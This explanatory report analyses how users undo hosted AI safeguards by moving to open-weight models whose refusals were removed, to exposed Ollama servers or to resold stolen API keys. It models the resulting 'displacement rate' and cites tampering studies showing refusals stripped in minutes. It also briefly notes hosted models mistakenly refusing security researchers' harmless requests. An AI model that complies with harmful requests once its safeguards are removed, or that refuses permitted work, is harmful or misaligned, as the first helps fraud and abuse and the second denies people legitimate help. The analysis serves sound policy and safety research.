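# How far users undo the safeguards of hosted AI models by moving to modified open-weight models and unmonitored channels

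## Hosted models, open-weight models and the routes around a safeguard

A hosted AI model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, runs on its provider's servers. Users send it requests over the internet but never hold the model itself. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or DeepSeek's R1, is one that anyone can download, run on their own hardware and alter. Companies that offer hosted models rely on safeguards, which are any measures meant to prevent harmful use, from training the model to decline certain requests to closing a customer's account. Most of these measures work only as long as the provider runs the model. A user blocked by a safeguard can give up, or can try to get the same help from a downloaded model or an unmonitored service. How much protection a safeguard gives therefore depends partly on what blocked users do next.

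### What the provider controls, and what a download leaves behind

A language model is in practice a very large file of numbers, so anyone who has the file has the model. Training sets these numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns a request into an answer. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story from 2026, compares them to knobs and dials in a machine.

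Developers choose how much of a model to share. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale that runs from models no outsider can query, through chat applications and interfaces for other software (APIs), to releases that include the weights, training data and code. Developers of most models called "open source" publish the weights but keep the data and training code to themselves, hence the term "open-weight". An open-weight model can also be hosted. A cloud company can run one on its own servers with filters and monitoring around it, and its customers then use it like any other hosted model. Michael Scovetta of Microsoft says in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) that open and closed models can share many of the same risks, and that how those risks play out "depends on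 the deployment".

A provider that runs its own model has several layers of control. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes these layers and what happens to each once people can download the weights.

| Safeguard | On a hosted model | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Part of the weights, and out of the user's reach unless the provider offers fine-tuning | Arrive with the file; the user can remove them |
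| Filters on requests and answers | The provider runs them | The user can switch them off or never install them |
| Customer checks and misuse monitoring | The provider knows the account and can see the requests | The developer sees nothing |
| Account closure | The provider can cut a user off | There is no account to close |
| Updates and withdrawal | Reach every user | Reach only those who choose them; old copies go on working |

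Two OpenAI models illustrate the difference in the last row. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hugging Face, the platform that distributes those copies, could take the file down. Bengio and colleagues regard such removals as a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, but motivated ones can look for a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere.

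Trained refusals are the only safeguard that always comes with the model file, and users can remove them in two main ways. Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller set of examples, which changes how the model behaves. Firms use it to adapt a model to legal drafting or a minority language, but it can also undo the training that taught the model to refuse, sometimes unintentionally. Direct weight editing changes some of the model's weights without further training. Its best-known form, "abliteration", produces a model that no longer refuses requests. Safeguard removal covers both methods and produces a modified model, which its users often call "uncensored".

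Removing a model's safeguards tends to leave its other abilities intact. In guidance that Help Net Security describes, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without reducing its performance on tasks. Casper and colleagues argue that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so developers can at best make the work onerous. That work has recently become easier, since automated tools can finish it in minutes.

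### The routes, from the furthest to the nearest

An unmonitored channel is a way of using a model where nobody who could intervene sees the requests. Users can get around a hosted model's safeguards by at least five routes, which differ in who, if anyone, can still see their requests.

Running a modified model on one's own computer is the route furthest from any provider's oversight. Once the user has the file, the model works without an internet connection, and neither the developer nor anyone else can see the requests without getting into the computer.

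People who lack the hardware or patience to run a modified model can use a commercial service that runs one for them. This is also a hosted model, so the operator could read requests and close accounts, but it has little commercial reason to do either because it is selling the absence of refusals. The service is an unmonitored channel only if the operator keeps no record of requests, even records it never acts on. Evidence on these services is thin. Casper and colleagues cite research that identified variants of open-weight models tuned specifically for malicious tasks. This shows that such models exist, but not how many people pay to use them.

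Then there is somebody else's exposed server. Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware. It accepts requests only from the same machine unless the owner changes that setting, and it asks for no login, so an owner who opens it to the internet has opened it to everybody. For SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne worked with Censys, a firm that scans the internet. Over 293 days they recorded 175,108 such hosts in 130 countries, with a persistent core of about 23,000 behind most of the activity. Strangers do find these machines. In a scan of 10 November 2026 the security company Rapid7 saw signs of outside access on 4,209 of 7,675 exposed Ollama servers, or 54.8%, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*. (The two totals are not comparable, because one counts every host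 that appeared over most of a year and the other comes from a single scan.)

The signs Rapid7 found are entries in each server's list of installed models. They show that outsiders loaded or created something there, but not what anyone asked or whether a hosted model had turned that person away beforehand. It is unclear how many exposed servers would answer a request that a hosted model declines. The most common model families on them are ordinary ones, Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, and the family name does not indicate whether the refusals are still in place. SentinelLABS found 201 hosts with standard instructions telling the model to drop its safeguards, and treats that figure as a lower bound. On every exposed server, people can use a model without its provider seeing their requests. The server's owner could look at the traffic, but probably does not know there is any.

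Resold or stolen access lets a user return to the hosted model under another customer's name. Criminals steal the credentials a company uses for paid AI services and sell the use of them. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026) covers findings by Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, on "LLM Mixers", services that pool stolen access and sell subscriptions to it. One of them, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, compared with $100 to $250 for a comparable legitimate subscription. One supplier of stolen keys to Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in costs. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* describes a similar case reported by the security firm CrowdStrike.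 In May 2026, an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes through one compromised account, and many of them appeared to come from the attacker's own customers.

The model's trained refusals still apply on this route, and the provider can still see the requests, so the channel is not strictly unmonitored. But the provider can no longer link a request to the person who sent it. If it closes the account, it cuts off the victim, and the buyer waits for the reseller to find another key. Jet Night has announced several outages, which the researchers attribute to victims discovering the theft and revoking their keys. This route also overlaps with the use of exposed servers, because the attackers in these cases look for open endpoints as well as credentials.

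The route that changes the least is using a personal account with the same provider. An employee can do this if their company forbids a chatbot or allows only a version that the company logs. All the provider's safeguards for personal accounts still apply, but the employer's rules and logs no longer cover the requests, so the employer can't see them.

Attackers could also steal a hosted model's weights, rather than access to it, and run the most capable models on their own machines with no oversight. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

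### Defeated, removed or left behind

Talk of "eroding" safeguards can refer to any of three events, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

A user can defeat a model's safeguard without switching to another model, usually with a jailbreak, a prompt phrased so that the model answers a request it would ordinarily decline. Posing the request as a poem has worked. Developers have made jailbreaking harder, but attackers still succeed at a high rate, according to Bengio and colleagues. Both open-weight and hosted models are vulnerable, but on a hosted model the provider may spot the exchange afterwards, fix the weakness and close the attacker's account.

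A user can remove a safeguard from a downloaded model, which leaves the refusals of hosted models unchanged. But anyone can download a modified model that someone else has uploaded, and thousands are available. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. They seem right about incentive, but skill matters less when users can download a model with the safeguards already removed.

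A user can also leave the hosted model for one of the routes above. A provider cannot prevent this by improving its own safeguards, and whether a restriction prevents harm or relocates it depends on whether users leave. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model makes leaving worthwhile. A user who moved to an unmodified one would escape the provider's monitoring, but the model would still refuse many of the same requests. A user who can jailbreak the hosted model has no need to leave, so a provider that blocks a jailbreak may send some of its users elsewhere.

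Suppose three people want a script for a fraudulent phone call. Ana asks a hosted model, is refused and drops the idea. Ben is also refused, but he downloads a modified model and gets the script from that. Carl, who has run open-weight models at home for years and never used a hosted one, gets the same script from the same sort of model as Ben. The safeguard worked as intended on Ana. It only made extra work for Ben, and the provider can no longer see his later requests, which it might have noticed. Carl's case doesn't show a hosted safeguard losing its effect, because none ever applied to him. A count of downloads would not distinguish Ben from Carl, and it would leave out Ana.

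Ben's case is plausible. WXXI News reports that a user on one cybercrime forum who wanted AI for scam calls asked how to get around a model's guardrails, and another member recommended a tool for removing them. It is not known whether the first user took the advice. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, but that ranking does not show how many of the people involved tried a hosted service first.

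Carl's case is also less simple than it looks. If he avoids hosted models because he knows they would refuse him and keep a record, then the safeguard influenced his choice even though he never encountered it. These cases differ in what each person would have done if the hosted model had no safeguard, and no server log contains that information.

### Leaving for ordinary reasons

Many people leave or avoid hosted models without wanting anything harmful. Some are tired of hosted chatbots refusing innocuous requests. People who work in security are especially likely to be refused by mistake, because a question about defending a system can look much like one about attacking it. Hugging Face turned to open models while fending off an attack in the summer of 2026. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, counts cybersecurity research and catching "bad actors" among the legitimate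 uses of models without guardrails. A researcher at a US counterterrorism centre told NPR that police might use such a model to simulate a possible terrorist attack.

Others object on principle. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a widely used tool for removing safeguards, complains that a "very small set of entities" decides what a model may say, and thinks unrestricted models should not be available only to the powerful. Whether or not he is right, someone who shares his view may have no harmful request in mind.

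Users may move to open-weight models for privacy and control without objecting to the safeguards on hosted models. A hospital or law firm that runs a model on its own hardware does not have to send sensitive data to a third party. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by August 2026, also cites the wish not to depend on a single provider. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or open models and stand to gain from this shift, but they acknowledge that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace.

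Price may move more people to open-weight models than any of this. Revolut, a European digital bank, says its coding costs fell by 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. The German software company SAP has replaced some of its most expensive models with open-weight ones, and in a survey by the consultancy Capgemini, nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more of the cheaper open-weight models over the coming year. So when hosted use falls and open-weight use rises, the cause may be price rather than refusals. Revolut's engineers have still left the providers' monitoring behind, as Ben did, and they will have no controls unless Revolut builds them.

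## How much of a safeguard's effect is lost when users move

Revolut's engineers left hosted models over price, but Ben left because one refused him, so only his move counts against the safeguard. The displacement rate measures the loss from moves like his. It is the rise in use of alternatives that a restriction causes, divided by the fall it causes in use of the hosted model.

D = increase in use through alternatives ÷ decrease in use of the hosted model

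If a new filter reduces requests to a hosted model by 1,000 a week and increases requests to modified models and unmonitored services by 300 a week, D is 0.3. Ana gives up, so her requests count toward the 1,000 but not the 300. Carl's requests count toward neither, because he would run his own model with or without the filter.

Competition authorities use almost the same measure to judge mergers. The US Department of Justice's *Evaluating Competition Among Firms* defines the diversion ratio as the share of one product's lost sales that would go to a second product after a change in terms, such as a price rise. The share that would go to a group of rival products is called the "aggregate diversion ratio" or "recapture rate". D is a ratio of this kind, where the change in terms is a refusal and the rival products are all the routes out of the hosted service.

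### From requests to harm

D counts requests, but the purpose of a safeguard is to prevent harm. Let h_H be the average harm per use on the hosted model, among the uses that the restriction ends, and h_A the average harm per use on the alternative. A restriction that ends N uses removes N × h_H of harm from the hosted model and adds D × N × h_A elsewhere. The share of the benefit lost is therefore:

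L = D × h_A / h_H

When L is greater than 1, the safeguard backfires and total harm goes up.

In one hypothetical case, D is 0.3 and each use of the alternative does 0.6 times as much harm as a use of the hosted model, so the safeguard loses 18% of its benefit. In another, D is 0.8 and each use of the alternative does 1.5 times as much harm, so the safeguard loses 120% of its benefit. For every 1,000 units of harm it prevents on the hosted model, users cause 1,200 elsewhere.

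Both ratios can arise in ordinary circumstances. If a modified model produces a working scam script 60% as often as the hosted one, and nothing else differs, h_A/h_H is 0.6. Now suppose the two models are equally good, but the hosted provider would detect one misuser in three and close the account before any damage. Two thirds of the hosted misuse then does harm, compared with all of the misuse elsewhere, so the ratio is 1.5. With both differences the ratio is 0.9, so a clearly weaker model is nearly as harmful per use as the hosted one because no provider is monitoring it.

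Some oversight can remain after users move. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that when a specialised hosting service runs an open-weight model, the developer may be able to arrange some monitoring with that service. Such monitoring would lower h_A somewhat, but customising the model can raise it. People have fine-tuned open image models to make sexualised pictures of specific individuals, and once someone shares such a version, others need little skill to use it.

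For some kinds of misuse, though, escaping the provider's monitoring changes little. For example, Kapoor and colleagues doubt that a provider could reliably tell an attacker's search for software vulnerabilities from a defender's. In such cases, the ratio depends mostly on how good the alternative is.

### How the rate depends on cost

A simple choice model connects D to the burden of switching to an alternative. Each user picks the hosted model, the alternative or neither, and picking neither is worth zero. Let v be the value to the user of getting the answer, and c the total burden of using the alternative instead of the hosted model, including money, time and legal risk.

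If v and c captured everything, each user would move whenever v exceeded c and give up otherwise. Real people differ in ways that no such pair of numbers captures, so economists add a random term to the value of each option for each person. The most common version, the logit model, uses a bell-like distribution for this term that keeps the algebra short. The odds of choosing the alternative over nothing come out as e^(v−c) to 1. Once the hosted model is out of reach, these are the only two options left, so:

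D = e^(v−c) / (1 + e^(v−c))

This gives a D of 0.12 when v − c is −2, 0.50 when it is 0 and 0.88 when it is 2. Value and cost are measured relative to the size of the random differences between people, not in dollars, so −2 describes someone for whom the alternative is clearly not worth the trouble, with some chance of an exception.

Increasing the alternative's drawbacks (c) has the largest effect on users who could go either way. Raising c by one unit lowers D from 0.50 to 0.27 for a user with v = c, but only from 0.88 to 0.73 for a user with v − c = 2. For a user with v − c = −2, D falls only from 0.12 to 0.05, because there was little displacement to prevent. A lower-quality alternative helps the safeguard by both raising c and lowering h_A.

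In a logit model, when an option disappears, its users divide among the remaining options in proportion to the shares those options already had, so the appeal of the hosted model does not affect how its users divide. *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios* (Conlon and Mortimer, 2021) gives the fraction who move from product j to product k as s_k/(1 − s_j), the share of people who choose k divided by the share who do not choose j. Suppose that of 100 people with the same harmful task, 60 use a hosted model, 10 use an alternative and 30 drop the idea. If the hosted model then refuses all 60, 15 of them should move to the alternative and 45 should drop the idea, the same one-to-three split as among the other 40. D, the fraction who move to the alternative, is then 0.25.

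### When a few users do most of the harm

The value of v − c varies among users who meet a refusal. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models opportunistic misusers separately from sophisticated adversaries because a safeguard that a sophisticated user can remove may still deter casual misuse. Separating these groups also substantially changes the calculation of displacement.

In an invented example, a hosted model now refuses 1,000 misusers. 950 are casual, with v − c at −2, and each does one unit of harm. The other 50 are determined, with v − c at 2, and each does 20 units. For simplicity, everyone who moves does as much harm on the alternative as on the hosted model.

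| Group | Users | D | Users who move | Harm before the restriction | Harm that moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 950 | 0.12 | 113 | 950 | 113 |
| Determined | 50 | 0.88 | 44 | 1,000 | 881 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.16 | 157 | 1,950 | 994 |

About 16% of the users move, but about 51% of the harm moves with them. A provider that counted only users would think its safeguard had kept 84% of its effect. Using the overall D of 0.16 in the formula for L gives the same wrong answer, because the formula assumes that the people who move are as harmful as the people who give up. A mixed population requires calculating the harm for each group and then adding the results.

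So a safeguard can lose much of its effect even when the displacement rate is low. The size of the loss depends on how much more harm determined users do than casual ones, and the factor of 20 used here is invented. The loss would be 16% if determined users did no more harm than casual ones, and 76% if they did 100 times as much.

A safeguard that loses 51% of its effect is still worth having. It prevents 956 units of harm out of 1,950, and 837 of those 956 come from the casual group, the users who looked least dangerous to begin with.

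The rate also depends on which users a safeguard drives away. Conlon and Mortimer show that an average diversion ratio reflects both which customers leave and where each would go next. Under their assumptions, a customer's next choice is the same whether the product becomes more expensive, gets worse or disappears, but each change drives away a different mix of customers. In one well-known car-market dataset, ratios based on buyers' second choices understated the share of departing buyers who would choose none of the other cars by around 30%, compared with ratios for a small price rise.

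In the invented population, D is 0.12 for a warning screen that puts off only the casual users and 0.88 for closing only the determined users' accounts, even though the hosted model and the alternatives are the same in both cases. It would be a mistake to assume that a displacement rate measured after one kind of restriction applies to another.

### Where the simple model goes wrong

The proportional split is a strong assumption. The logit formula overstates D if people use a hosted model because they lack the hardware or patience for anything else, and understates it if they want the answer more than the people who never asked. According to Conlon and Mortimer, only the plain logit and linear demand models produce constant diversion ratios, and researchers should be nervous about assuming either.

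The choice of demand model can substantially change the estimate of diversion. *Demand Estimation for Rationally Inattentive Consumers* (2026) compares two models of demand for 20 tuna products. Average diversion to the "outside option", which means buying none of the 20, was 0.941 in the logit model and 1.388 in a model where shoppers also decide how much effort to put into learning about the products. The figure can exceed 1 because a price rise on one product made some shoppers give less attention to the others, which then also lost sales.

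Something like this could happen with AI models, in either direction. A refusal might put some people off asking any model, which would make D negative. D could rise above 1 if others learned from news of a crackdown that modified models exist, or if users sent far more requests after moving to a model with no refusals and no charge per request. The logit formula excludes these cases because its D always lies between 0 and 1.

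Costs also change with time. Much of the cost of an alternative comes at the start, in finding a model and getting it to run, and the next request costs little. Someone who shrugs off one refusal may decide to move after the tenth, so D a week after a restriction is probably lower than D a year later. New open-weight releases reduce c for everybody. If one release lowered it by two units in the invented population, D would rise to 0.50 for casual users and 0.98 for determined ones, and the share of harm that moves would go from 51% to 75% without any change to the hosted safeguard. (Commey deals with time differently, by having each actor obtain a substitute after a random delay.)

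Another problem is that the choice model assumes each user picks exactly one option, when some users combine them. A user might ask a hosted model for a polite customer-service script, which it would write, and then use a modified model to adapt the script for fraud. The two models are then complements, so a better hosted model makes the modified one more useful. A restriction that moves this user to a modified model for one step may barely reduce their use of the hosted one, which would leave the denominator of D close to zero. There is also no sensible way to divide the harm between h_H and h_A when both models were needed to cause it.

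Substitution can also be partial. Commey notes that a model may be an adequate substitute for finding software vulnerabilities but not for carrying out an intrusion on its own. This is a good reason to estimate D for a specific task rather than for misuse in general.

The hardest objection to answer is that the factor of 20 depends on measuring all harm as a single quantity. Fraud losses are measured in money, but the injury to someone in a fake sexual image is not. A small chance of a mass-casualty attack might outweigh everything else or hardly matter, depending on a probability that nobody knows. Calculating L separately for each kind of misuse avoids some of these problems, but when a safeguard affects several kinds at once, somebody still has to decide how much each one matters.

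D can overstate the loss because it includes legitimate users who switch. A security researcher who moves to an open-weight model after a mistaken refusal adds to D, but she wasn't going to cause harm with either model. A safeguard that refuses many harmless requests can therefore have a high displacement rate and a low L.

### Displacement in crime and carbon

Criminologists have argued for decades about whether guarding one place just moves crime to another. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, measures that make a particular crime harder to commit in a particular setting. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, the review found displacement in 26% of the instances where researchers looked for it. It found the opposite effect, "diffusion of benefits", in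 which crime also falls outside the target area, in 27%. Where displacement did occur, it was on average smaller than the gains.

The 26% is how often researchers saw any displacement. It doesn't measure how much crime moved each time, so it is not a D of 0.26. Still, the review is decent evidence against assuming that people always find a way round an obstacle.

It is doubtful how far this applies to AI models. A burglar who finds one street well guarded has to look for another and take a fresh risk with each burglary, while someone who finds a modified model can use it for every later request and easily give copies to friends. Victims also report burglaries in the next street, so police can count them, whereas using a model on a private computer leaves no public record.

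Carbon leakage is closer in form. When a government makes companies pay for their emissions, some production may move to places where emissions are free. The leakage rate is the rise in emissions elsewhere divided by the cut at home. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) found 25 modelling studies with comparable estimates, which ranged from −8.25% to 90% with a mean of 27.27%. It also cites an estimate of 42% for the US power sector, which could exceed 100% after adding the effects of higher coal exports and gas production. A rate above 100% would be a backfire in the sense used above.

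In contrast, when Chen and colleagues pooled three studies of what companies actually did, they found no statistically significant effect on international trade. One likely reason is that vulnerable European industries received free permits during most of the years studied. However, there was clear evidence that companies shifted investment away from regulated places. If AI users behave similarly, a study done shortly after a restriction could miss people who are slowly setting up an alternative.

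Carbon research also offers a real example of losses that are typically low but sometimes high. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) estimated leakage for many combinations of country and manufacturing sector. The median was around 3%, but the average was 14% because leakage was much higher in small open economies and in sectors such as basic metals.

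In the modelling studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed, covering another 10% of the world's emissions was associated with a carbon leakage rate about 4.7 percentage points lower. Hosted providers could expect a similar gain from acting together, because a user refused by one could no longer turn to another. But a later agreement could not recall weights that people have already downloaded, whereas a country outside a carbon scheme can still join it later. A tonne of carbon dioxide also does the same damage wherever a factory emits it, so the leakage rate is already the share of the benefit lost. For AI models, calculating that share also requires an estimate of the harm ratio h_A/h_H, which can matter as much as D.

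### Displacement and marginal risk

Arguments about open-weight models usually turn on a different measure, marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues define it as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. To assess it for a given threat, they would have an analyst:

1. describe the threat and who would carry it out;
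2. establish how large the risk is without open models;
3. establish what defences already exist;
4. look for evidence of what open models add;
5. consider how easily defenders could adapt;
6. state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

Their preliminary analysis found a low marginal risk for automated vulnerability detection and a considerable one for digitally altered intimate images. Both judgements date from early 2024, when models were far weaker, so the one on vulnerabilities in particular may no longer hold. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found the risk analysis incomplete in all but one. This does not seem to have improved much. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing each new release with existing tools and proprietary models, and notes that most evaluations still do not do this systematically.

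Marginal risk concerns whether to release an open-weight model, and compares a world that has the model with one that doesn't, while D concerns whether to restrict a hosted model, given the alternatives available. One can be high while the other is low. If an open-weight model offers nothing that a search engine doesn't, its marginal risk is close to zero, yet a hosted safeguard against the same information may lose nearly all its effect, because people can get the answer from the open-weight model or the search engine. If a new open-weight image model lets many people like Carl do harm that they could not do before, its marginal risk is high, but those people add nothing to D if none of them would ever have used a hosted service.

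The two measures overlap when a release makes it easier to leave a hosted model. If a hosted safeguard blocks 1,000 harmful requests, and a new open-weight model raises D from 0.12 to 0.50, 380 more of those requests reach an alternative. The resulting harm is part of the new model's marginal risk, along with any harm from people like Carl.

Both calculations depend on an accurate baseline. In the choice model, the option "nothing" was harmless, but a user who gives up on AI may look the answer up on the web instead, and a count limited to AI models would then understate the loss. Kapoor and colleagues also warn against assuming that hosted models are safe. If most misusers can jailbreak a hosted model, an open-weight release adds less risk than it seems to. In that case, the hosted safeguard was already preventing little harm, and a low D would not show that it works.

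## What it costs to leave a hosted model

The choice model used one number, c, for everything a user gives up by leaving a hosted model, but the parts of c differ greatly in size. As of 2026, removing a model's refusals costs almost nothing, and a computer that can run a decent model costs a few thousand dollars. But no open-weight model, at any price, matches the best hosted ones. Some parts of c can be negative, because an alternative may be cheaper or more private than the hosted model.

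### Removing the safeguards

In 2026 the Financial Times used a publicly available tool to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times' reprint of the Financial Times report. The modified model answered questions about a poison, which the original had refused to do. The tool's developer said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, so people may not have to wait long for a version of a new model that doesn't refuse requests.

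That test covered one model and didn't show whether its answers were right. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, making 40 attempts with different settings for each pairing of model and method. From each set of 40, they kept the version that complied most with harmful requests, as long as its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, had dropped by no more than 10%. They rated compliance from 0 to 1, on a scale that also reflects how specific and convincing an answer is.

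All 21 models scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering. The models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no added defences reached 0.86 to 0.90. One of them, Mistral-7B-Instruct, scored 0.64 before any tampering.

The University of Waterloo's press release about the study, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, describes the models as 21 of the most popular. That is generous, since five are versions of a single Llama model that other researchers had hardened against tampering, and none has more than 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The team also tried fewer attacks on two larger models. Under the same attack, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion version, and a Llama model with 70 billion scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the smaller version. Size gave no protection within that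 range, but the largest open-weight models of 2026 are much larger.

For some tasks, open-weight models have few effective safeguards to remove. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models on hacking tasks and found that safeguards hardly got in the way (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, 2026). DeepSeek V4-Pro refused occasionally, but the refusals did not hold. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model helped with exploit development and offensive operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A user who wants this kind of help may not need a modified model. CAISI notes in its assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, that stronger refusals would make little difference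 to someone who can remove them.

Removing a model's safeguards costs little money. Casper and colleagues estimate that even a model that withstands thousands of steps of fine-tuning (a step is one small update to the weights) might fall to an attack that takes minutes and costs tens of dollars. Only the first person to modify the model has to pay this. Ben, who downloaded his model ready-made, spent nothing on removal. But he took on a different risk, because a model that many people have modified is more likely to contain a hidden behaviour that one of them added.

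### Hardware and skill

Running a model usually costs more than modifying it. In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a top gaming card that cost under $2,500, could run models as good as the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. Someone who already owns such a card would pay almost nothing extra. Epoch warned that developers are more likely to tune small models than large ones for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

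The largest open-weight models don't fit on a single consumer graphics card. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, from July 2025, has 235 billion parameters. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, a common setting, it takes up about 118 gigabytes, while the RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory. A user who wants the full model has to buy several cards or rent a server, so a small hardware budget means a worse model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its research on the subject, reports that in October 2025 the best open-weight models of any size were about three months behind the frontier, while the best that fit on one card were 6 to 12 months behind.

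Demanding tasks also take a lot of computing power. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000. The cost of removing a model's refusals is small by comparison.

The skill required is harder to measure. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that removing safeguards once took a more informed and persistent person, but "nowadays it's much easier for the average person". The newspaper's own test supports him, but its reporters already knew such tools existed and had a reason to try one. Someone whose request has just been refused first has to learn that the tools exist. They also need to get a model running, although programs like Ollama have made this much easier.

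Users need skill to judge a model's answers, and no tool supplies it. A fraudster can tell whether a phone script sounds plausible, but someone who knows no chemistry can't tell whether an answer about chemistry is correct, and a modified model will give an answer even when it's wrong. A weaker model is therefore a bigger disadvantage for an unskilled user than for a skilled one, who can catch its mistakes.

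### What removal does to quality

If removing the safeguards also made a model stupid, leaving would cost more than the figures above suggest. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, built software to check this. It removes the safeguards from a model, then measures what the model knows, how often it complies with dangerous requests and how well it writes. The main measure combines two of these:

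effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology that the model gets right. To measure compliance, the researchers rephrased the more dangerous of those questions as open-ended requests and scored the responses. The safety gap is the model's effective capability after its safeguards are removed minus its effective capability before.

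The gap depends on model size, as an invented example shows. Suppose a small model answers 50% of the questions correctly and a large one 80%. Removing the safeguards raises both models' compliance from 10% of requests to 95% and leaves their accuracy unchanged. Accuracy times compliance then rises from 0.05 to 0.475 for the small model, a gap of about 0.43, and from 0.08 to 0.76 for the large one, a gap of 0.68. The large model's gap is wider because it was more accurate to begin with, since removal changed compliance equally in both.

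Dombrowski and colleagues removed the safeguards from Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and compliance rose sharply. Larger models answered more questions correctly, and the gap between models with and without safeguards grew with size. The larger models kept or improved their knowledge after the removal.

Multiple-choice accuracy is a rough guide to danger. Random guessing among four options scores 25%, and recognising a right answer takes much less skill than planning or carrying out an experiment. The researchers also say that their small datasets may not reveal everything a model can do. Comparing scores before and after removing the safeguards is still informative, and it gives no sign that a user loses much.

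Careless removal of safeguards can damage a model. When Hossain and colleagues dropped their 10% limit and picked the most compliant version of Qwen3-8B, one form of tampering had cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. That version answered almost anything, but often uselessly. An experienced modifier would test for this and try again. A casual user who downloads a badly modified model may conclude that modified models are no good.

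### The capability lag

Users who leave also lose quality because even the best open-weight models trail the hosted ones. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

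AISI tested only hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before. AISI also simulated an attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier for hacking. AISI treats the simulated attack as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. It also thinks the open-weight models can do slightly more than its set-up showed.

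Lyptus Research estimated that open models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones on offensive cyber tasks, The Decoder reported. By coincidence, the length of task that the leading models can handle has also recently been doubling every 5.7 months, so an open model would manage tasks about half as long as the best closed model could.

| Estimate | Published | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
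| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | 2026 | Offensive cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |

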